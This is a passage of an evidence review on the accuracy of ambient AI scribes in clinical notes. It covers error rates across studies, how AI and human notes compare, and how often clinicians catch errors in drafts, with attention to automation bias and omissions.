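*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a scribe used with real patients rather than in staged consultations. At UC Davis Health in California, 31 physicians volunteered to try it in July and August 2024. The scribe generated 7,545 drafts, and the physicians rated 356 of them. They found omissions in 18% of the rated drafts, hallucinations in 11.5% and accidental inclusions in 9.3%. In four drafts, they reported bias that might lead to unfair treatment.

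Taylor and colleagues conclude that 94.7% of the notes were free from significant errors. Physicians rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it, and only errors rated 4 or 5 counted as significant. Many clinicians would also call some of the errors rated 3 significant. For example, one note wrongly recorded that the patient was on methadone, and another added a history of osteoporosis without evidence. Only 68% of the drafts had a perfect score, so physicians found some fault in almost a third.

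The other 5.3%, or 19 drafts, had at least one error rated 4 or 5. One falsely stated that the patient had diabetes, another left out the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue, and a third had the wrong dose in the plan. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained an error this serious, an average of 13 per physician over two months.

These figures probably miss some errors, especially omissions. The physicians checked the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, so they could not report a missing detail that they had also forgotten. Most of them rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested. As early volunteers, they may also have been more forgiving of the scribe than their colleagues would be. However, the drafts date from 2024, and the product may have improved since.

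### Two simulations from 2025

Researchers can check notes without relying on memory by using consultations whose contents they already know. For *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro and colleagues (2025) turned 11 real visits into scripts, which junior doctors and researchers read aloud to two commercial scribes. The junior doctors found 127 errors in the 44 draft notes, and 70% of the notes had at least one. Omissions made up 83% of one scribe's errors and 54% of the other's. The second scribe's notes had more irrelevant or misplaced text.

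In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played 14 simulated visits to four commercial scribes and a free one, then checked the notes against lists of what each should contain. On average, 26.3% of those items were missing or wrong, and about three-quarters of the errors were omissions. The free scribe omitted or got wrong 46.1% of items, compared with 17% to 23% for the commercial ones. Each note contained an average of three errors that could cause moderate or severe harm.

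The most dangerous error came from the free scribe. A clinician treating a patient who had pneumonia and sepsis planned to admit the patient to hospital immediately and start a named antibiotic. According to the note, the clinician would consider admission and start antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection. A nurse or doctor who followed that note could have delayed treatment for a condition that can kill within hours.

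Anderson and colleagues also traced how many errors in the notes began as transcription errors. The four commercial scribes' transcripts had about 14 meaningful errors per visit, and about a fifth of these, fewer than three per visit, reached the note. Notes from all five scribes averaged 16 errors, so most errors probably arose when the language model wrote the note. Better microphones and speech recognition would help, particularly with drug names, but most of the errors would remain.

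### Why the rates disagree

Fox and colleagues tested how much the error count depends on the reviewer's instructions. They took 1,295 of the possible errors, from 115 notes, and had the same AI model review them twice. The model upheld 9.3% when told to reject any candidate it defensibly could, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if minor or arguable. The notes, transcripts and model settings were the same both times.

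The share of notes with an error also depends on how strict the review is and which model does it. The strict panel found errors in 27.8% of these 115 notes, and the lenient reviewer found them in 96.5%. GPT-5.5 alone, with the strict instructions, found errors in 54.8%.

A strict count is a reasonable guide to how many notes contain an error that would be hard to explain away, while a lenient count is closer to how many a careful clinician would want to edit. None of these figures is the true rate, so a vendor could honestly report the strict count and a critic the lenient one.

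People's judgements also vary. Fox and colleagues cite work by Bergman and colleagues (2026), who were all employed by a scribe vendor. In that work, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while unaided clinicians found them in 6.2%.

| Source | What the rate measures | Who judged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues, all notes | notes with at least one error | AI panel, strict instructions | 31.3% |
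| Fox and colleagues, 115 notes | notes with at least one error | AI model, lenient instructions | 96.5% |
| Taylor and colleagues | notes with less than a perfect score | physicians, about their own visits | 32% |
| Taylor and colleagues | notes with a potentially serious error | physicians, about their own visits | 5.3% |
| Biro and colleagues | notes with at least one error | junior doctors who had read the scripts | 70% |
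| Anderson and colleagues | expected items missing or wrong | researchers with a checklist | 26.3% |

The 31.3% and 32% in the table are close only by coincidence, since the two studies used very different methods. The shares of notes with an omission are more comparable, at 15.4% for Fox and colleagues and 18% for Taylor and colleagues, but one set of reviewers had transcripts while the other relied on memory.

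Studies also disagree about which errors are most common. Omissions were only 23.1% of the findings that Fox and colleagues verified, far below the shares in the two simulations. Their strict reviewers upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A reviewer can easily show that a dose is wrong, but can argue that the note didn't need a missing fact. The reviewers also rejected some omissions because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, even if a reader would not look there. AI reviewers are poor at detecting missing facts, so the true share of omissions is probably higher than 23.1%.

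### How to read a quoted rate

The unit can make the same scribe look excellent or poor. A large project that Fox and colleagues cite, by researchers with ties to a vendor, found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences in AI-written notes. A salesperson could fairly describe that as 98.5% of sentences being free of hallucinations. But a clinician signs whole notes. If hallucinations were spread at random, then:

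share of notes with a hallucination = 1 − (1 − share of sentences with one)^(sentences per note)

If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, independent of the others, a 30-sentence note has about a 36% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9853^30). Hallucinations probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would mean fewer affected notes with more errors in each. The 36% also excludes omissions, which the project counted separately as a share of transcript sentences.

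Readers also need to know how bad an error had to be before it counted. Fox and colleagues describe a vendor that reported capturing 90.2% of the relevant information. The vendor had counted missing information as a defect only if it was major or critical, which readers could not have known from the figure alone. Taylor and colleagues' 94.7% should be read with the same care, although they explain their threshold.

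The measured error rate also depends on what reviewers compared the note with, since a reviewer without a recording or transcript will miss many omissions. Rates based on users' complaints or corrections are likely to be too low for the same reason.

Finally, the error rate should come from consultations like those where staff will use the scribe. A rate from quiet English-language visits to a general practice is weak evidence about a psychiatric ward or a clinic that relies on interpreters. Even a carefully measured rate from another hospital may not apply if that hospital used a different template or an older version of the product. Fox and colleagues couldn't obtain a version number for any of the three scribes they tested.

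### Whether human notes are any better

Doctors' own notes contain errors too, as defenders of AI scribes often point out. Healthcare Innovation's *Study: Patient Concerns Often Missing From Medical Records* describes research in which 92% of notes included psychosocial issues the clinician raised, but only 45% included those the patient raised. Doctors also record examinations they did not do. In a study of junior emergency doctors summarised by the vendor Dolbey, the notes listed a median of eight body systems examined, while observers counted 5.5.

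The notes that researchers use as models of good practice have similar faults. For a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox and colleagues used AI to compare 98 notes written by clinicians with the transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy. The British notes averaged 10.7 and the American notes 7.1, and missing facts were the most common problem in the British set. These figures are not comparable with the scribes' 31.3%. The comparison counted facts that were in the transcript but not in the note, and a good short note leaves out plenty of them. The discrepancies also didn't have to pass the strict panel that reviewed the scribes' errors. The main test had no human-written notes for comparison, so it can't show whether scribes make more errors than the clinicians they assist.

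Several studies have directly compared AI and human notes, with conflicting results. The one that tested the most products is a Veterans Health Administration study led by the physician Ashok Reddy. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses, wrote notes from recordings of five standardised primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and the human notes scored higher on average in all five cases.

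The gap between human and AI notes varied widely. Epocrates reports that for a patient with back pain, in a recording with background noise, human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and AI notes 20.3. For chest pain the scores were 42.2 and 34.8, and for heart failure 38.4 and 32.8. The scores measure overall quality, including organisation and usefulness, so they cannot be converted into a number of errors. The scoring method has also had problems with consistency, and Fox and colleagues cite a study of emergency department notes in which two ratings of the same note had a correlation of only 0.07. But with 30 raters and a gap of more than 20 points in the noisy case, inconsistent scoring is unlikely to explain the whole result.

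The vendor Suki compared its own scribe with physicians and got a closer result. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 97 real visits in five specialties. One physician in each specialty wrote notes from the recordings, and two reviewers rated each note without knowing its source. They flagged hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The physicians' notes scored slightly higher overall, at 4.25 out of 5 against 4.20. Even so, the reviewers preferred the AI note 47% of the time and the physician's 39% of the time, perhaps because the AI notes were more thorough and better organised.

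Reviewers flagged hallucinations in 31% of the notes by Suki's scribe and 20% of the physicians' notes. The finding that the scribe did worse is rather credible because most of the researchers worked for Suki. The conditions also favoured the scribe, since the researchers excluded visits in other languages and recordings too poor to transcribe. The physicians' rate is surprisingly high, given that they could replay the recording. Reviewers may have flagged reasonable inferences as hallucinations, in which case some of those flagged in the AI notes are also harmless. The gap of 11 percentage points is more informative than either figure alone.

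*Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe* compares unedited AI notes with doctors' handwritten notes from 49 real encounters at Groote Schuur Hospital in South Africa. The AI notes were better in 48 encounters and tied in the other, averaging 4.9 out of 5, compared with 2.9 for the handwritten notes. Serious errors, including hallucinations, were at least five times as common in the handwritten notes.

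These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared AI notes with different kinds of human notes. In the Veterans and Suki studies, people wrote notes from a recording, with no patient in front of them. At Groote Schuur, clinicians had written the human notes by hand during ordinary care. A hospital that replaces brief handwritten notes may well get more accurate records, while a clinic whose doctors already type careful notes has less to gain and could lose accuracy. If the AI replaces a human scribe, the outcome may depend on the patient's age. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison of 710 emergency visits in which AI and human scribes produced notes of similar quality for adults, but the AI notes were worse for children.

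All three studies comparing AI scribes with clinicians rated uncorrected drafts, but it is the signed note that affects patients. An AI draft that starts out slightly worse than a doctor's own note could end up better if clinicians catch most of the errors. If they catch few, signed notes would compare much as the drafts did. Doctors who write their own notes know whether they examined the patient, but when they sign a draft they have to notice if the scribe has added an examination that didn't happen.

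### Accents, noise and language

Noise seems to harm the notes more than accents do, at least in simulations. The 23-point gap in the Veterans study came from the recording with background noise, although a single case can't show that the noise caused it. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* reports that the human advantage was not statistically significant in two other visits, which featured accented speech. In another set of simulations, *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries* found no significant difference in total errors between accents or between patients' personalities. Results for people with speech impairments were less consistent.

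Speech recognition on its own has trouble with accents. Fatapour and colleagues, in work summarised by Synapse, tested two speech recognition programs, Whisper and WhisperX, on clinical speech and found significantly more errors for non-native English speakers. Passing the transcripts through a language model, GPT-4o, restored the lost accuracy. A scribe's language model can likewise correct many misheard words from context, which may explain why accents had little effect on finished notes in the simulations. It is less likely to recover the right word when several would make sense, as with two drugs for the same condition.

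*Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of research on clinical documentation, reports that speech recognition programs still mishear drug names, measurements, negations, and the words "left" and "right". They got more than 94% of brief "yes/no" cues wrong. If a patient answers a question about allergies with "uh-uh", the transcript may therefore contain no usable answer, and the language model writing the note must leave a gap or guess.

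Clinicians who use scribes every day are more concerned about accents than the simulations suggest they should be. Several whom Guo and colleagues interviewed blamed accents or unclear audio for mistakes in medical terms. They also described drafts that mixed up who said what when a relative or an interpreter was present. Most of them used scribes often, so dislike of the technology is unlikely to explain their complaints. But interviews can't show how often these mistakes happen, and simulations with one clear speaker at a time leave out much of what makes a real consultation hard to follow.

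There is much less evidence for consultations in languages other than English. Fox and colleagues tested only English consultations, and Suki's researchers excluded non-English ones. Clinicians who work through an interpreter therefore can't assume that these error rates apply. They may also find the draft harder to check, because they don't speak the patient's language.

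## How many errors reviewers catch

Reviewers miss a large share of the errors in AI drafts. In the experiment closest to ordinary clinic work, primary care physicians let through about two-thirds of the flawed drafts. In another, clinicians had the source document and spent 11 minutes on each draft, yet found only half of the missing information. Experienced radiologists did better, catching most of the errors planted in radiology reports. In an older study of notes produced by speech recognition, reviewers removed nearly nine-tenths of the serious errors.

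The share of errors that a reviewer notices and corrects is the catch rate. It determines how many of the errors in drafts end up in the record:

errors left after sign-off = errors in drafts × (1 − catch rate)

Physicians at UC Davis judged that 5.3% of the drafts they rated, or 53 in every 1,000, had a potentially serious error. If reviewers caught a third of those errors, about 35 of every 1,000 signed notes would still contain one. If they caught half, about 27 would, and if they caught nine-tenths, about 5 would. These catch rates are illustrative, because Taylor and colleagues did not measure how many serious errors remained after sign-off.

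### Patient messages with planted errors

To measure how many errors reviewers catch, researchers have to know where the errors are, and the simplest way is to plant them. Biro and colleagues, who also ran one of the 2025 scribe simulations, planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician saw 18 messages with drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and could edit each reply before "sending" it.

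Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes all four drafts. One had a typo in a medication's name, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill without prompt treatment.

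At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. On average, physicians missed the errors in two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one physician corrected all four drafts.

Seven to nine physicians sent each flawed draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four must have edited the draft without correcting the error. A hospital that counts edited drafts as checked would therefore have included some that still contained the error.

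Afterwards, 95% of the physicians said the drafts were helpful, 90% said they were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use. These opinions are understandable, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error and may well have saved effort. But 19 of the 20 physicians had just sent at least one patient a flawed reply, so their confidence is weak evidence that they had caught the errors.

Fox and colleagues, who collected published figures on how well people detect errors, report that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. This is a little surprising, since omissions are usually harder to notice. The patient's message may have helped, because it was short and contained the warning signs that the reply did not address. A clinician checking a scribe's note often has no similar text to compare it with.

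With only 20 participants, the individual figures are imprecise. Five catches out of 20 are compatible with a true catch rate of about 11% to 47%. The patients were also fictitious, so the physicians had no history with them and no one could be harmed. In a real clinic, a doctor who knows the child has diabetes might react faster, but might also be answering the message between appointments, whereas the participants had set time aside for the exercise.

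### Clinicians with the source beside them

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, studied errors that a language model had made by itself when summarising doctor-patient conversations and hospital records. Three clinicians compared the summaries with the sources, highlighted important content that was missing and edited the text. The study was designed to test CARE, software that flags likely errors, but the clinicians worked without it in 38 of the 75 reviews.

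In those 38 reviews, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions (95% confidence interval 41% to 60%). Fox and colleagues call this figure an optimistic upper bound because the clinicians had the source in front of them. The clinicians removed or rewrote 47% of the sentences that contained hallucinations. A review took 11.4 minutes on average. By comparison, the experienced scribe users timed in Singapore spent 4.5 minutes per consultation on all their documentation, including checking the draft.

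Individual results varied widely around the average. Without the software, one clinician found 70% of the omissions, another 63% and the third 20%. All three co-authored the study, so they presumably understood the task and had reason to take it seriously. If colleagues in the same clinic differ this much, a hospital's average catch rate is a poor guide to how well any one clinician checks.

The 50.4% also depends on what counts as an omission. GPT-5 listed the missing facts, using a human-written summary as a guide to what mattered. The clinicians highlighted about 33 sentences per review, and only 15% of those were on the model's list. They may have passed over some listed facts because they thought them unimportant, in which case the figure understates their vigilance. However, when two clinicians independently labelled a sample of documents, the model agreed with them nearly as well as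 they agreed with each other, so its list was reasonable even if another clinician's would have been different.

### Software that flags errors

When CARE's flags were switched on, the clinicians or the software marked 79.0% of the omissions, and the reviews took no longer. The share that clinicians marked themselves rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, but this increase could be due to chance.

It is less clear whether the flags improved the summaries. Bedi and colleagues had GPT-5 check 70 of the edited summaries and found that editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points whether or not the clinician had seen flags. No clinician scored the final text, so this result is tentative. A flag helps the patient only if the reviewer acts on it, and one of the three clinicians relied less on the flags and rewrote most summaries from scratch.

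Software can also check notes without a clinician. Fox and colleagues took notes that they had repaired to match the transcript, removed one fact from each, and asked AI reviewers to find the notes with omissions. Asking only whether anything was missing worked badly. The two best methods first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The first flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. The second flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. When the removed fact also appeared elsewhere in the note, the first method flagged none of 57 such notes and the second flagged four.

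On real drafts from three commercial scribes, the same two methods flagged 51.7% and 85.1% of the notes with a confirmed omission. But they also flagged 22.4% and 44.2% of the notes in which an earlier review had found no error. Some of those flags may have been right, because the earlier review was strict and probably missed omissions. Even so, clinicians who get a warning on almost half of their apparently sound notes may soon stop reading the warnings. When Fox and colleagues reset the threshold for the second method, its false alarms fell to 5.2%, but it then caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions.

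### Where reviewers did better

Experienced radiologists have done better at finding errors. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, gave 12 radiologists 100 Chinese emergency reports, half of which contained planted errors, 64 in total. Some reports confused left with right or centimetres with millimetres, and in others the conclusion left out an abnormality described earlier. Residents, who are still in training, found about half of the errors. Attending and senior radiologists found between 68.8% and 93.8%.

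Radiologists, not AI, had written these reports, and a careful reader could find many of the errors from the report alone. For example, the findings might describe a fragment beside the left little finger while the conclusion puts it on the right. By contrast, a scribe's note that omits an allergy can contain no contradiction. The radiologists also knew that their task was to find errors, and half of the reports had one. Even under these conditions, the residents found only 25% and 50% of the critical omissions in the comparisons that Shen and colleagues report.

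The most encouraging figure comes from a study of speech recognition, cited by O'Kane and colleagues, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes by 88%, from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is fair evidence for human review, but there are several reasons it may not carry over to ambient scribes.

Speech recognition transcribes what someone said, so a mistake often leaves an odd word in the middle of a sentence. A language model writes its own sentences, and its description of an examination that never happened reads as smoothly as its description of a real one. Doctors who dictate a note have already decided what it should contain, while people who use an AI scribe first see the wording in the draft. Dictation also leaves fewer omissions to find, because the software doesn't select which facts to include.

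The number of errors caught also depends on who the reviewers are and how much time they have, and O'Kane and colleagues report neither. A professional editor working through a recording is a much stronger safeguard than a doctor with the next patient waiting. The 88% result shows that review can remove most serious errors from some kinds of draft, but a hospital should not assume that review will work as well for its scribe.

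| Source | What people reviewed | What they could compare it with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PcMED Project, on Biro's experiment | AI replies to patients, planted errors | the patient's message | caught about a third |
| Bedi and colleagues | AI summaries, omissions | the full source | found 50.4% |
| Bedi and colleagues | AI summaries, hallucinated sentences | the full source | removed or rewrote 47% |
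| Shen and colleagues, residents | radiology reports, planted errors | the rest of the report | found about half |
| Shen and colleagues, attending and senior radiologists | radiology reports, planted errors | the rest of the report | found 69% to 94% |
| O'Kane and colleagues, on an older study | speech-recognition notes | not stated | 88% fewer clinically significant errors |

### Scribe notes and nurses

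The collection of human detection rates that Fox and colleagues compiled in August 2026 includes no experiment with errors planted in scribes' notes, and none with nurses. In the closest test, two physicians judged whether clinical texts contained a wrong statement, and they were right 81% and 69% of the time. These scores include correct texts that the physicians recognised as correct, so they don't show what share of errors the physicians caught. None of the errors in the test was an omission.

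It is hard to say whether clinicians would catch more errors in a scribe's note than the physicians in Biro's study caught in messages. Clinicians were present at the consultation, so they should be more likely than a stranger to notice when the note records an examination that never happened. But a note is usually longer than a message, and the clinician may be checking it hours later, after seeing several other patients. The physicians at UC Davis found many errors in their own drafts, but the researchers had asked them to look for them, and nobody checked what they had missed.

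Nurses who receive an AI summary at handoff are probably less able to catch errors than doctors who check their own consultations. They have no memory of the events, so they can find an omission only by reading the chart, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. A catch rate measured on those doctors would probably be too high for nurses.

### What clinicians change at work

Hospitals can easily measure how much clinicians edit, because the software stores both the draft and the final text. In the UC Davis pilot, the vendor supplied this measure for 960 notes. Physicians left 14.9% of them unedited. In the median note, they changed 9.0% of the words, which would be 27 words in a 300-word note.

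One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words, and another changed 69.3%. Some of this variation may reflect specialty, since the median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine), although the otolaryngology figure is based on only 21 notes. Some may also reflect taste, since a physician who rewrites every draft in a personal style will have a high percentage without necessarily finding more errors.

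The 14.9% of notes that went unedited did not necessarily go unchecked, because a physician can read a draft carefully, decide that it is good enough and sign it. Physicians in the same pilot had no quality concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, so far more drafts were acceptable than went unedited. The edit counts do not show how many of the 143 unedited notes contained some fault. The number would be about 46 if these notes were no better than the rated ones, and zero if physicians left only the good drafts alone.

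To tell whether a note went unedited because it was accurate or because the physician missed its errors, someone would have to compare it with a recording of the visit. Logs of how long each draft stayed open would help a little, since nobody can properly check a full page in three seconds, but a draft can be open without anyone reading it. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of notes that go unedited. If it rises sharply while the drafts are no better, physicians may be checking less carefully.

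Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, looked at what the edits contained. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts from two scribes with the final text for 200 encounters, which involved 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. They sorted the changes into 713 passages, some of which fell under several headings:

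| What the edit concerned | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and other orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social context | 17.8% |
| Terminology | 11.6% |
| Language style, including certainty | 7.2% |

Most of the editing therefore changed medical content rather than prose. In one example from Guo and colleagues, a draft recorded the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg. In another, the clinician changed "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy", a more specific diagnosis. Only someone who had read the passage would make these changes, which is some evidence that clinicians who edit are doing more than tidying.

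But Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the study cannot show how many notes clinicians signed unchanged. They also compared drafts with final notes rather than with recordings, so their figures leave out any errors that clinicians missed or left in place. Some edits corrected the scribe's mistakes, while others added details the clinician knew but had not said aloud.

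Only 4.1% of the edited passages changed how certain a statement was, for instance from "due to" to "likely due to". Yet clinicians interviewed at Irvine complained that drafts turned their possible diagnoses into definite ones. This may happen less often than the complaints suggest, or clinicians may often fail to notice it, since a missing "likely" is easy to overlook, especially for someone who remembers saying it.

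### How much people say they check

In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) asked staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, directly how much they check AI output. They received usable answers from 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists between January and March 2026. Of these, 56 used generative AI for documentation at least once a week, mostly for referral letters and discharge summaries. Nearly nine in ten of these regular users used ChatGPT. The tools were publicly available, so the staff had presumably mostly chosen them themselves.

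On average, the regular users said they checked 70.3% of the outputs line by line before putting them in the record. The true figure may well be lower, because people tend to overstate how careful they are. Even by their own account, about three in ten outputs got a partial check at most, although 64.3% of these users had already come across an error that could have affected a patient's care. Most (73.2%) were also concerned about factual errors, almost the same share as among other respondents.

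These users had chosen the tools but did not check everything the tools wrote, and those who trusted the tools more checked a smaller share of the outputs. The correlation was modest (−0.31, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), and it does not show which came first. Trust may lead people to check less, but people who check less also find fewer errors and so have less reason to lose trust.

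The survey measured how often people check, while the experiments measured how much they find when they do. A hospital needs both figures to estimate its overall catch rate:

overall catch rate = share of drafts checked × share of errors caught in a checked draft

If staff check 70% of drafts and catch half of the errors in those, they catch 35% of all errors. The two figures come from different people doing different work. Quickly skimming the other drafts would catch a few more errors. But if staff left those drafts unchecked, they would catch only 70% of all errors even if they caught every error in the drafts they checked.

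## Why checking fails, and how much time it would take

Clinicians who check AI drafts tend to trust the tool, and they often have only their memory to compare the draft with. Experiments with text from language models show directly that reviewers miss omissions and that wrong advice misleads physicians. The evidence that waning attention, fluent wording and fading memory make checking worse is indirect or comes from other kinds of work. Clinicians could check more carefully, but about one extra minute per draft would use up all the time an AI scribe saves on average.

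### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested for it by having 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

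When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists got 19.8% right, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, points out that the experiment used a simulated AI, that no patient's care was at stake and that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use. The last objection is weaker for scribes, because Fox and colleagues confirmed errors in 31.3% of the scribes' drafts, close to the 30% of test cases in which the radiologists saw wrong suggestions. A bigger limitation is that a radiologist picks one rating with the image in view, whereas a clinician compares a page of prose with a conversation that is over. The experiment is good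 evidence that trained people defer to wrong suggestions, but it can't show how often clinicians catch errors in notes.

Experience may protect people better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging arteries) in 20 brain scans. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable with or without it. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the contrast with the mammography experiment may be partly due to chance.

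The closest evidence for language models comes from a randomized trial that Sánchez describes. Forty-four physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six written cases and could consult a model's suggestions. Some received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the others. Their task was to diagnose patients rather than check a record, but they were reading the same kind of text that a scribe produces.

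Biro's experiment with patient messages is closer to daily paperwork but doesn't isolate automation bias. All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so nobody knows how many would have missed the child's ketoacidosis if they had written the reply from scratch. People also defer to other people. In an experiment Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A clinician might therefore trust a human scribe's draft just as much.

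### Attention when most drafts are fine

People find it hard to keep looking for something that rarely appears, and Sánchez notes that vigilance also declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. At UC Davis, 5.3% of drafts contained potentially serious errors. If errors occur at random at that rate, ten drafts in a row have a 58% chance of containing none (0.947^10). The mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions to make the system look credible, and scribe users will often have the same experience by chance. But every group in the experiment saw those ten, so it can't show how much the good start contributed.

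If attention falls as drafts improve, better scribes will reduce signed errors by less than buyers expect. Suppose a new version halves the number of errors, but clinicians who used to catch half of them now catch a third. Signed errors then fall by only a third. These figures are invented, and the idea that attention falls as drafts improve comes from research on other monitoring tasks. The Romanian survey's link between trusting AI and checking less is consistent with that idea but doesn't prove it.

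### Fluent text

Some errors are obvious to anyone who reads the draft. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account of an AI scribe in a Dutch-speaking clinic, reports that the software turned pantoprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid, into "plantenzorg", or plant care. It turned nebivolol, a blood pressure drug, into a statement that the patient reported having no fun. After a patient described a history of cancer, another draft advised continuing chemotherapy. That advice would look normal in many medical notes. The clinicians caught the error, perhaps because cardiologists don't usually give such advice, but an oncologist might have missed it.

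O'Kane and colleagues suggest that a fluent note with a serious error may get less scrutiny than a rough draft. Sánchez also thinks it plausible that confident wording worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. Researchers could test it by planting the same errors in rough and polished versions of a note. An AI scribe could also flag low-confidence passages, but O'Kane and colleagues list this as a possible future feature.

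Even reviewers who know exactly what was said disagree about what counts as invented. In *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation* (Foo, Tan and colleagues, 2026), three Australian GPs watched videos of four simulated consultations and rated 20 notes, 16 written by AI scribes and four by doctors. The GPs' agreement on whether notes were free from hallucination was 0.30, where 1 would be perfect. Judging this is hard partly because doctors routinely write down things they infer. One doctor recorded a high body mass index when the conversation had covered only the patient's weight. A clinician who finds a similar line in an AI draft may accept it because it sounds like something they would have written.

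### Omissions and fading memory

To catch an omission, a reviewer has to remember the missing fact or find it elsewhere. Bedi's clinicians missed half of the omissions in a language model's summaries, even with the source beside them. Foo's three GPs, who had just watched the consultation, agreed much more about whether notes were thorough (0.88) than about hallucinations. This suggests that people can judge completeness fairly consistently while a visit is fresh in their minds, but the evidence is limited to three raters and 20 notes, and their agreement doesn't prove that they noticed every gap.

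Research on breast screening suggests that an AI tool can make people less likely to notice what it missed. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten NHS readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. If notes work the same way, a clinician who sees a neat medication list might be less likely to ask whether a drug is missing, but the study tested only images.

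Scribes may also leave clinicians with fewer notes of their own to check the scribe's against. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, the Toronto simulation with nine primary care physicians, those working without a scribe typed for an average of 194 seconds during the visit. With a scribe, they did not type during the visit, and although they could write reminders by hand, they did so for an average of only 1.7 seconds. Doctors who rely on a scribe therefore usually lack the rough independent record that typing during the visit would have given them, and have only the scribe's version.

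The Toronto physicians finished each note before seeing the next patient, so the simulation didn't test what happens when physicians sign notes hours later. The physicians at UC Davis typically rated their drafts about four hours after the visit, but nobody compared them with colleagues who rated theirs immediately. Memory fades over a working day, but it is unknown how many more errors clinicians miss as a result.

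Scribes could reduce this problem if they help clinicians finish sooner. In the University of Pennsylvania study *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, clinicians with a scribe closed more appointments on the same day, an improvement of 9.3% according to epocrates. That is better than leaving notes until the next morning, but "same day" can still mean late in the evening, after many other patients.

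### Recordings and transcripts

A recording or transcript could make up for a poor memory if the clinician can still open it. Kaiser's 14-day limit on recordings leaves plenty of time for a therapist who signs the note the same evening.

A full check can be impractical even when clinicians have access to the recording or transcript. Replaying 20 consultations of 15 minutes each takes five hours. Reading is faster, but a 2,000-word transcript still takes more than eight minutes at 240 words a minute. Clinicians are therefore likely to use the source mainly to look up a sentence they doubt. They can catch a hallucination or a wrong dose this way, but not an omission, because there is no sentence to look up.

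Awkward software discourages even quick checks. O'Kane and colleagues describe a comparison of scribes in which signing in and starting the product took four to seven steps. Someone who has pasted a draft into the health record may have to go back to a separate program to find the transcript. Neither Bedi nor Biro compared reviewers who had the source with those who didn't, so the benefit of easier access is hard to estimate.

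### Flawed notes signed in a day

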